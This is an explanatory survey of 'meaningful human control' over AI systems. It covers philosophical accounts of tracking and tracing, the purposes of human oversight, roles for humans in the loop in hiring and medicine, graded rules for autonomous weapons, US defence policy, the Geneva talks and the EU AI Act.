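Even one driver has several reasons at once. A car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, and be rested for work tomorrow. Philosophers who extended the account have ordered such reasons by how closely they influence what the system does.

| Distance from the car's action | Example | Who typically has the reason |
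|---|---|---|
| Closest: an immediate intention | Brake or steer left now | The driver |
| Further: a plan | Get home safely tonight | The driver |
| Furthest: a norm or value | Help the victims of a crash | Legislators and society |

More distant reasons usually come earlier in time and are more complex. The plan to go home, for example, contains many intentions to turn, brake and accelerate. Only the order of the reasons matters, not the length of the delay before the action. Someone steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth may wait 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to avoid a crater is still closer to the action than the plan for the mission.

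A fatal crash in 2016 shows what the ordering adds. A Tesla in "Autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and the driver, who was supposed to be watching, did not intervene. The car was responsive to his immediate intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond adequately to that plan, because it neither recognised the lorry nor slowed down and stopped earlier, when he ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. Proponents of the ordering conclude that more automation could have given people more control over the car, which is hard to express when control is described in terms of a human's place in the loop.

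They also offer designers a simple rule. The car should follow an immediate reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and it should follow the most immediate of the reasons that remain. If a driver steers towards a wreck in thick fog, the car swerves around it because the driver planned to get home safely. If another driver sees the wreck and tries to drive past without helping, the car disables the controls, pulls over and calls the emergency services because society imposes a duty to help.

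The second car is under more human control only in the sense that it puts lawmakers ahead of its driver. The rule's proponents do not insist on such cars and say a different rule could favour individual freedom. Their rule also causes problems in emergencies. Taken literally, it would stop a driver from crossing a solid line to avoid a child, because the law behind the line is a more distant reason than the intention to swerve. A designer could reply that protecting life is a still more distant reason, but would then have to rank laws and values against each other, and distance alone may not be enough to rank them.

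A more practical worry is that cars cannot understand reasons of this kind. Proponents reply that tracking is a property of the whole arrangement. For example, a barrier between a car and a cycle lane can make the car's behaviour fit a planner's reasons without the car understanding them.

### Whose reasons, and what kind?

The word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of acting. For the driver who wants to pass the wreck, impatience is a motivating reason to continue and the victims' injuries are a normative reason to stop. One critic of the account says that most writers have taken tracking to mean tracking something close to motivating reasons, and argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative ones. Otherwise, a machine that carried out its operator's worst impulses would count as being under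 meaningful human control.

This objection is hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's concession that a system under meaningful human control may still serve bad ends. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack. In their view, the weapon meets both conditions, because it does what the commander wants and she is clearly culpable. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails that condition, and a deliberate attack by a fully responsible person is outside meaningful human control. If tracking concerns motivating reasons, their verdict makes sense, but it is less clear why they call the reasons "moral".

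The critic also draws a consequence for moral theory. Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that normative reasons are agent-neutral, or the same for everyone. Others allow agent-relative reasons, such as a parent's special reason to help their own child. If everyone has the same reasons, it is hard to see how a system could track the commander's reasons and not the programmer's, so tracking could not help to determine which of them is responsible. Anyone who wants to use tracking to assign responsibility in this way therefore seems committed to agent-relative reasons. This will not trouble most engineers, but it makes the account less neutral between moral theories than it looks.

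Another critic points out that a system could meet the tracking condition with no human involved in a particular decision. If a machine could recognise moral reasons and respond to them as a person would, its control would resemble human control without any human exercising it. Researchers in machine ethics have tried to build such machines, but the critic doubts that they should.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking is only one of their two necessary conditions. The other, tracing, requires a person who understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody would be responsible. It is less likely to satisfy people who want a human to make the decision itself, since the only person who meets the tracing condition might be a designer who finished work years earlier.

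Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say that in medicine, the physicians themselves must have control and responsibility. Tracing a decision to just any human, such as the lawmaker who is legally responsible for the system's role, is not enough, because a lawmaker cannot answer for what happens between a doctor and a patient. This is stricter than the 2018 wording, which requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. It also brings back part of the architectural view, because it matters again who is present when the decision is made.

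### Reasons that never reach the system

A system cannot respond to a reason that nobody can express. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio connect this with epistemic injustice, which includes giving people less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. They describe several ways a score like NarxCare's can shut out a patient's reasons. Doctors may treat the patient as a source of data and not ask for their account. A patient whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in their ability to contribute. Others may choose to stay silent because they expect the score to count for more. Inviting patients to participate would not be enough, since they might still say nothing or find that nobody listens.

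Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others. In one study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio offer little direct evidence that the scores cause patients to censor themselves, and mostly argue that it is plausible. *Privilege Under Review* (2026) makes this objection to the wider literature on health AI, arguing that without support for certain assumptions, there is reason to think no epistemic injustice occurs. It also disputes that such injustice necessarily conflicts with meaningful human control. Even if it is right, the case of the pet's medication shows that a system can miss a decisive reason the patient could easily have supplied.

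People may also not know their reasons in advance. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) writes that artists who work with generative AI often discover what they want by reacting to what it produces. A program that predicts an artist's taste from past choices may respond perfectly to old preferences but make new ones less likely to form. A record that the artist used to like blue doesn't explain why blue would suit this picture. Cao therefore wants artists to be able to revise their reasons as they work, and to have those revisions change the direction of the work. Rejecting one image is not enough if the program keeps returning to the same style.

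### Loop language in US defence policy

Some military lawyers have reached similar conclusions through more practical arguments. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. DiNapoli shares the familiar complaints that these labels depend on where someone draws the loop and set no standard for what the human contributes. DiNapoli also objects that the labels describe people by their position relative to the machine, when policy should keep the machine subordinate to people.

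DiNapoli also complains that focusing on the loop draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The crew had become confused after steering control accidentally shifted to another station. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, but federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. The case looks much like the failure of tracing between programmers and commanders, except that here the people at the controls bore the consequences.

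The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also leaves a gap, because it covers weapons but not software that only helps to find targets. It therefore does not apply to three systems the Army tested in 2020, one that compiles targeting data, another that recognises threats and generates coordinates, and a third that matches targets with weapons. DiNapoli would apply a single test to the whole process, under which human control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can do this when they design and test a system, operate it, or supervise it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. Similarly, a father may let his own child walk ahead to a busy road because he has spent years teaching the child to stop, but will stay close to a neighbour's child.

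Unlike several earlier definitions of meaningful human control, this test does not always require the ability to intervene. DiNapoli thinks this requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do. Even the C-RAM gun in its fully automatic mode could be under meaningful control, because it applies judgements that engineers programmed into it.

The test is simpler than tracking and tracing, but it omits some of what they require. Being able to shape an outcome does not ensure that the system responds to the right reasons. DiNapoli also expects accountability to follow naturally once a state has ensured control. But the programmers and commanders in the earlier example could together understand and shape a weapon and still leave nobody responsible.

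The two accounts could also differ over how people come to understand a system. DiNapoli thinks that extensive testing can provide enough understanding even if nobody can explain a system's inner workings, much as Kepler understood how the planets move before Newton explained why. That may be true if the tests vary the right things. Someone who tested the wolf classifier on thousands of photographs in which every wolf was in snow and every husky was on grass would still not know that the classifier relied on snow.

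## The view that the reason for wanting control decides its form

How much a person needs to know about a system depends on why they have control over it. A recruiter who wants to avoid the software's worst recommendations may only need to know when it tends to fail. An applicant who wants to challenge a rejection needs to know why the software gave them a low score. Some writers think that the purpose of control also determines who should have it, at what stage and with what powers.

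The philosopher Jovana Davidovic has defended this view mainly for weapons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026), which is mostly about AI agents, argues that people disagree about where human judgement belongs in an attack partly because they want it for different reasons. People who call for human control usually discuss who should control a system and when, but not what the control is for. Designers then have very little to work from, and nobody can later check whether the control has achieved its purpose.

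### Five purposes

The fullest version of the view lists five purposes for human control. People may want a system to be safe and precise, somebody to be responsible and accountable for it, its use to respect morality and human dignity, the public to have a democratic say and give its consent, or institutions to remain stable.

People can make a system safer if they are better than the machine at part of the task, or if the right decision depends on context that is hard to model. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) mentions software that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well because doctors gave them much better care, so relying on the software alone could have been disastrous. A doctor who knew this could use the software and still treat those patients as urgent.

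If safety is the only reason for wanting human control, a person should have whichever role measurably works best. They might make the final decision, supervise, or only choose when to deploy the system, or there might be no operator at all. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, argues that if a weapon works better without a human in the loop, keeping one there for safety's sake is very hard to justify. The explanation people need for safety is also fairly modest. Operators mostly need to know the common ways the system fails, so that they know when to distrust it. Someone deciding whether to use it in a new environment also needs to know what data its designers trained it on.

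Measuring what works best is difficult because developers test the operator and the machine together and adjust both. Davidovic imagines a targeting system whose testers wrongly distrust it whenever a legitimate target stands next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers' decisions improve. But the change also makes it easier for an operator to accept whatever the machine recommends. This may be an improvement if the operator is there for safety and the tests resemble real use, but it is a loss if the operator is there to make an independent moral judgement.

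Responsibility and accountability can require different things. Accountability sometimes only requires knowing why a system decided one way and not another, for example to check whether its reasons were lawful. A program that estimates which inputs most influenced the result may be enough. Responsibility requires a person, because nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible. On this view, an organisation has a lot of freedom in choosing that person. It can follow its existing chain of responsibility or even choose arbitrarily, as long as the choice is clear.

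The form of control also depends on the kind of responsibility it is meant to support. The law could make a system's owner pay for any malfunction, whether or not the owner was at fault, without requiring anyone to control the system as it runs. Moral blame requires more, because a person who could not have formed a justified belief about what the system would do may have a good excuse. They therefore need enough of an explanation to form such a belief.

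When the reason for wanting control is dignity, designers have much less freedom about where to put the person. On most accounts of why it is wrong for a machine to kill someone, a person must be the last link before the lethal act and, in a meaningful sense, the immediate cause of the death. A more accurate weapon would not remove the objection. People have similar worries about machines that make end-of-life decisions or distribute scarce medical resources. This view is less specific about what explanation the person making the decision needs. Presumably they need to know something about the individual affected, because a score alone gives them little to deliberate about.

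Davidovic doubts that dignity requires this in every case. Suppose one operator picks out a single target, while another draws a box on a map and defines the targets inside it, and both rely on equally good evidence. Davidovic is not persuaded that the two cases differ significantly in moral terms, except for any difference in how well the methods work. Someone can therefore agree that the purpose of control decides its form and still reject one of the purposes.

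Democratic engagement and consent give some of the control to the people a system affects. Even if a tool that predicts reoffending were precise and had equally low false positive rates for every racial group, prisoners seeking parole would still have reason to challenge its assessment of them. To do so, they need an explanation of their own case in terms they can dispute.

Institutional stability sometimes requires only the appearance of control. A company might keep a backup driver in its self-driving cars because pedestrians trust the cars more with a driver present, even if the driver makes no statistical difference to safety. For this purpose, the driver has to be visible but needs very little information.

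### Who has control, and over what

Designers, governments and the people subject to an AI system's decisions may need control over it, as well as its operator. They may need to control its training data, its inputs, its outputs or the contexts in which people use it.

For example, developers of a system for detecting skin cancer had 2,436 training images in which the patient's skin colour was recorded, and only 10 of them showed darker skin. The developers could have controlled this by collecting more images of darker skin. A doctor cannot change the training data, but one who knows about this shortage can give the system's results less weight for patients with darker skin. A government could ban the system from clinics where it performs badly.

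The people subject to a system are easy to overlook. A cyclist at a junction often tries to catch a driver's eye before deciding whether to go. If the car drives itself, catching the passenger's eye is useless, so the cyclist loses some control despite never having operated the car. A signal that the car has detected the cyclist would restore some of that control, but more training for the passenger would not.

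*Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that policies on military AI need a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), where Davidovic works, the taxonomy distinguishes the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. The targets are the things a policy is meant to govern. Davidovic's later paper gives control, judgement, deliberation, and the preservation of human intent or values as examples of types. One type can be present without another. For example, a missile may carry out its commander's intent perfectly after the commander can no longer stop it. That might satisfy someone who wants a person to be responsible for the strike, but not someone who wants a person to deliberate immediately before each death.

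### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Legal scholars have reached a similar position by asking why lawmakers require human involvement. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that even policymakers who deliberately add a person to an automated process rarely say what they want that person to do. The paper describes nine roles, and one person may fill several. The last column of the table matches each role to the nearest of the five purposes, though some matches are loose.

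| Role | What the person is there to do | Nearest purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt results to the situation, counter bias | Safety and precision |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Safety and precision |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Democratic engagement and consent |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those the decision affects | Morality and dignity |
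| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Responsibility and accountability |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Institutional stability |
| Friction | Slow the process down | None |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | None |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | None |

The roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions must understand how the machine reached them but may not need the power to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither that understanding nor that power.

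Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud shows what can happen when nobody has a corrective role. Without human involvement, it accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person reviewed the cases. The two groups of cases may have differed, but human review seems to have helped a great deal while still leaving a very high error rate.

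Three of the roles have no clear counterpart among the five purposes. Most designers try to stop a human reviewer from delaying the machine, but when the reviewer's role is to add friction, the delay can be the purpose. For example, a regulator may require human approval of each high-frequency trade in order to slow trading. Shorter lists of roles, such as the three that Amoroso and Tamburrini give for human control of weapons, leave out friction.

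The "warm body" role is often presented as another role. A profession that wants to protect its members' jobs can argue that only its members will catch the machine's errors. Crootof and colleagues object that this narrows the options, because better software might also reduce the errors. They give the example of an automated truck that must have an alert person at the wheel. That person might be there to correct the truck, to keep a job or to take the blame for a crash. Only correcting the truck requires working controls and enough time to use them.

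### Screening applicants for three different reasons

A company that wants human control over its applicant-screening software could mean at least three things, and each would give the recruiter a different task.

An employer that wants accuracy should compare how many errors each arrangement of software and recruiters produces. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 applications, the software alone misjudges 80. When recruiters can overrule it, they correct 20 of those errors but also overturn 35 correct recommendations, which leaves 95 errors. If accuracy is the only goal, the recruiters should stop overruling individual recommendations. They could instead help choose the training data or check samples of the results for new kinds of error.

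Real comparisons give mixed results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether the system was fair or discriminatory, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team reporting on the same experiment, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. On this evidence alone, a company would do better to improve the software than to add a reviewer.

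Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that lists of job candidates were fairer when recruiters took part in the search. They analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs for suitable candidates. Recruiters could consult a list of AI recommendations first or skip it and search by themselves. To measure fairness, Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which qualified women and men were selected. If a recruiter contacts 30 of 100 qualified women and 40 of 100 qualified men, the ratio is 0.75, and a common American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as unacceptable. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the AI's, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

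The two studies measured different things, but their results may also differ partly because the recruiters had different powers. Recruiters at Jobindex could search for people missing from the AI's list. The Danish result is also less certain because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly according to how difficult the job seemed. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters elsewhere who see these details might do worse. Even so, a company that wants fair shortlists has some reason to let its recruiters search for candidates as well as approve the AI's suggestions.

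If the company wants accountability, the recruiter may be the wrong person to focus on. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes AI tools at every stage of hiring, from writing the advertisement to analysing video interviews and predicting which employees will stay. A recruiter who approves the final list may not know that another supplier's program misread a qualification earlier. The manager who chooses the tools is better placed to answer for them. Nobody would have to approve individual scores, but the manager would need test results, a record of which version of a tool produced each score, and contracts that state who fixes what. The manager would also need power over the inputs, for example to exclude social media posts that might reveal whether a woman plans to have children.

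If control is meant to let applicants contest a result, they must know that software scored them, learn the main reasons for the score and be able to correct mistakes. The software's 92% accuracy is little help to a rejected applicant whose degree it overlooked. She also needs a reviewer who can consider more than the score and reverse the decision. Under European data protection guidelines that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, human involvement similarly counts only if it comes from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

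Appeals also need much less staff time than universal approval. Suppose the software rejects 240 applicants an hour and 5% of them appeal. Even at 10 minutes each, the 12 appeals take 120 minutes, which three recruiters with 135 minutes between them can manage. But appeals don't help applicants who never find out that something went wrong.

### Why the intended purpose matters

A system's intended purpose makes some reasons for human control much more pressing than others, though it does not settle why people should control the system. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile has no dignity for an automated defence system to violate. Dignity also has very little direct relevance when software predicts which sewers need maintenance. In sentencing, however, Crootof and colleagues think dignity and the need to justify a punishment might still be reasons to give a judge a central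 role, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do.

What a system is used for can matter more than how it is built. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles raises questions of safety and responsibility. If the same gun may also fire at crewed aircraft, dignity becomes relevant, even though the software and the operator's controls are the same. An employer might use a program that predicts which staff will leave to plan next year's recruitment. If the employer starts using it to choose whom to dismiss, each employee has a much stronger claim to an explanation and a chance to reply.

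### When the purposes conflict

Knowing the purposes of human control does not show how to rank them. A judge who can depart from an algorithm's prediction may treat defendants with more respect but also make more mistakes. Crootof and colleagues think it is debatable whether dignity is worth a large loss of accuracy. They want policymakers to make such trade-offs openly, but policymakers must still decide how much accuracy to give up.

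One alternative is a single standard. Gaube and colleagues assess human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they count unfair and degrading outcomes among the risks. This makes different arrangements easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how much indignity is as bad as a wrongful release from prison. The standard also leaves out the view that a machine should not sentence anyone, even if doing so harms nobody.

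Some conflicts disappear if different people serve different purposes. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight of how an AI system behaves over many cases. An analyst with a month of results can see that the software scores women lower on average, which a recruiter with one application cannot see. The company could therefore ask the analyst to monitor bias, the manager to answer for the system and the recruiter to hear appeals. The purposes would still conflict when an appeal reversed a correct decision.

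The view seems weakest when the purpose of control is to assign responsibility. A clear but arbitrary choice of person may settle who pays, but it does not make that person deserve blame. Crootof and colleagues describe operators who become "liability sponges", absorbing legal and moral blame for outcomes they had no real power to change. Blaming them can also shield the designers and managers who were better able to prevent the accident. Fair blame therefore requires something like the tracing condition, under which the responsible person understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

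Control for the sake of appearances can defeat the other purposes of control. Organisations have a motive to make automated decisions look as if people made them. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who seems able to help but can only repeat what the computer allows. People who would have objected to a machine may instead spend their time explaining the problem to someone who cannot fix it. The public also finds it harder to debate whether to automate such decisions if it thinks people still make them.

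Protecting appearances can still be justified. American judges must step aside from a case if they merely appear biased, because that can damage trust in the courts. But when a judge steps aside, nobody is misled about who decides the case. A backup driver who cannot make the car safer reassures pedestrians only as long as they believe the driver can. Davidovic calls such arrangements "pretend human control" and worries that they distract people from better solutions, which may include not using AI for the task.

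## Rules that grade control by task, setting and machine

An official deciding whether to accept a particular weapon or hiring program needs to know what power its operator must have. Some writers and lawmakers try to settle this with explicit rules, because a list of purposes and a general preference for approval over veto do not settle it. Under such rules, the purpose of control determines what a person must be able to achieve, and the task, the setting and the machine determine which architecture is good enough.

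### Three roles a person must keep

The most detailed proposal for weapons is Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They argue that control of a weapon is meaningful only if people fill three roles, and that people must fill all three for every weapon.

A "fail-safe actor" is a person who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive damage. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions against such harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini are willing to suppose that weapons will one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, but they expect different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have deliberately tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a soldier would be unlikely to make. A person might catch such an error even if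 the machine had the better average record. This argument assumes that the person prevents more mistakes than they add, which human reviewers do not always do.

A human controller serves as an "accountability attractor", making it possible to hold someone criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. A commander who sends a weapon against a lone radar station in a desert can be fairly sure of meeting this test. In a crowded city, where the weapon may misidentify what its sensors detect or run into enemy machines, the commander cannot be sure, and could plead ignorance after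 an unlawful killing.

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry goes away if conscientious commanders deploy such weapons only where they can tell that the attack will be permissible. She would blame a commander who deployed one elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander must then be able to predict what the weapon will do, which becomes difficult in a changing battle. They also reject making the state pay for all damage regardless of fault. They do not think compensation can replace a criminal conviction, because it repairs a loss but does not condemn a wrong.

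The person must also be a "moral agency enactor", meaning that a human, never a machine, takes the decisions that affect the life, body or property of people in war, including enemy soldiers. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we kill, and that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether the particular target should live or die. Burri replies that a machine following its program shows no more disrespect than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this comparison treats a decision to kill as only a check that the target is legitimate. Readers who share Davidovic's doubts about dignity will probably side with Burri, but they could still accept the other two roles.

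### Five levels and three kinds of condition

The roles describe what human control has to achieve. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey to describe the possible arrangements.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not choose targets | Selects targets and starts every attack | In |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | In |
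| L3 | Selects targets | Approves each one before the attack | In |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort | On |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets under goals set beforehand | Nothing after activation | Out |

Three of the five levels are labelled "human in the loop", but the label covers different jobs. At L2 the person compares several targets, while at L3 they answer yes or no to a single target.

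Requiring the same level of human control over every weapon would be simpler, but the rule could be too lax or too strict. The Dutch government came close to such a rule with its "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for a fixed target that planners have located in advance. But the approach helps very little with targets that appear during the operation, and it doesn't limit what the weapon does after launch. Forbidding all autonomy, by contrast, would outlaw defences such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells and have drawn few ethical objections.

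They propose "bridge rules" instead, which have an if-then form. The conditions concern *what* the mission is, *where* it happens and *how* the machine works. The first covers whether the weapon defends or attacks, whether people planned the targets in advance, and whether the targets are people, occupied vehicles or unoccupied objects. The second covers the presence of civilians, friendly forces and hostile machines. The third covers features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learned behaviour, swarming, or loitering over an area until a target turns up, as Israel's Harpy does. One of their examples runs roughly as follows:

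If a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (L4).

When no rule applies, the default is L1 or L2. Weaker human control is an exception that states must agree on internationally, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest only a few such exceptions. L3 could be enough if people have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It could also be enough for attacks on people or occupied vehicles in fully structured surroundings without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. L4, where the operator has only a veto, might be acceptable only for defence against objects. A system's ability to learn, swarm or loiter favours L1 or L2. L5 is unacceptable, even with limits set in advance ("boxed autonomy"), unless those limits are so tight that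 the operator is really making the targeting decision.

### A gun, a sentry and a swarm

If states agreed to all these exceptions, the rules would give the following results for a ship's gun, a robot that guards a border, and a group of armed drones that coordinate their own attacks.

| Weapon and use | What | Where | How | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun firing at missiles | Defends against objects | Open sea | Fixed program | L4 |
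| Same gun firing at crewed aircraft | Target has people inside | Open sea, no civilians | Fixed program | L3 |
| Border sentry in a closed military strip | Targets people | No civilians | Fixed program | L3 |
| Same sentry on a border farmers cross | Targets people | Civilians present | Fixed program | L1 or L2 |
| Drone swarm hunting vehicles in a town | Attacks vehicles, perhaps occupied | Civilians present | Learned, swarming | L1 or L2 |

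If states agreed on no exceptions, all five rows would be L1 or L2, and even the anti-missile gun could not fire until a person chose a target.

The sentry needs an operator's approval to fire so that the operator can first check whether the person in view is wounded or surrendering. If the operator had only a veto, the sentry might fire before anyone had looked. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a sentry on the border with the North, reportedly has a fully autonomous mode, which the model would forbid.

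The result for the swarm is harder to accept. If 40 drones each propose a choice of targets every two minutes, operators face 1,200 choices an hour. If a proper choice takes one minute, the army needs 20 operators working without a break. It would probably have to use fewer drones or slow them down. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept this, since they see it as an advantage that their rules tie the pace of attacks to human reaction times. A fast weapon is less likely to start or escalate a conflict by accident if it has to wait for a person to decide.

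The rules can also conflict. A swarm of small interceptors that protects a ship from missiles targets only objects, which suggests L4, but it swarms, which suggests L1 or L2. The model does not specify how to weigh the conditions, so states would have to negotiate a rule for this case. Other scholars would weigh the "how" condition differently. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that even a self-learning weapon's unpredictability need not rule out its use in restricted circumstances. It would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but accept some with a human on the loop.

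The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also proposed differentiated rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and allow the rest under strict constraints, including supervision and a veto. In practice, the two proposals differ over weapons that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The ICRC would permit such a weapon if it falls outside both bans and meets the constraints, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would hold it at L1 or L2 until states agreed otherwise. Their default protects people better against surprises, but it also lets any state block an exception it dislikes.

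### What the American directive exempts

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also grades weapons by task and setting, but mostly to decide which officials must approve a weapon before the armed forces build and use it. The January 2023 version still seems to be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update on 5 June and requires a review every year after that, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement.

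The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The text published by the U.S. Department of Defense exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, including those that defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks and those that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. Both kinds may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets, but the attack need not be time-critical or a saturation attack when the vehicle has no crew.

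The Department of Defense added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles in the 2023 version. The older wording covered only crewed bases and platforms. The usual reason for replacing approval with a veto is that people will die if the weapon waits, and this reason is much weaker when the vehicle is empty and the incoming attack may be slow. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as it defends itself against equipment and not people.

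Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, are also exempt, but only if they have no autonomous mode. The sentry needs no senior review if it always waits for approval, but it does if it also has an automatic mode for firing at people. The gun that fires at missiles is exempt, and probably remains so when it fires at crewed aircraft, since an aircraft is equipment. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require approval in that case because of the people inside. A swarm that chose its own targets in a town would need review, but the reviewers could allow it to operate with nobody watching it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a minimum level on the scale from L1 to L5.

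One provision closely matches the what, where and how conditions. It requires a new review of an approved weapon if the weapon's missions, targets, operating environment, algorithms or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the first approval no longer covers them. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for purposes outside its exemption.

However, Human Rights Watch notes that high-level officials can waive the senior review for urgent military need. It also notes that a department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The armed forces may have kept to exempt designs, or they may have interpreted the exemptions broadly.

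Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the directive as a good example of a differentiated national policy but object that a government can rewrite its own rules, so a weapon that fails a review this year may pass the next. Their objection looks more pressing since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and calls the current practice "human in the loop". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. War on the Rocks has pointed out that the directive does not require this.

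### What states agreed in Geneva

An international agreement would make it harder for one government to relax the rules alone. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of these weapons. Several military powers, including the United States, resisted. Switzerland suggested a milder approach, in which each state would review its own weapons strictly for compliance with existing law.

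The treaty's members endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini saw no consensus beyond it. States then agreed on the basic elements of a definition in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* The treaty's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, was to consider whether the existing laws of war are sufficient or new international restrictions are needed.

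The versions of the chair's draft for the talks that circulated in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, with "control", the word campaigners prefer. "Context-appropriate" also allows different levels in different situations, as Amoroso and Tamburrini want, but it does not specify the levels or who decides which one each context requires. Their model could fill that gap, and they expected that negotiable exceptions for weapons like Phalanx would make a control requirement easier for reluctant states to accept.

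### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law that regulates AI systems according to their purpose, but it exempts those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can therefore cover image-recognition software when the police use it to find suspects but not when an army uses it to find targets.

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. A vendor that advertises its program as a way to find the best candidates therefore cannot easily describe it as a filing aid in the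 manual.

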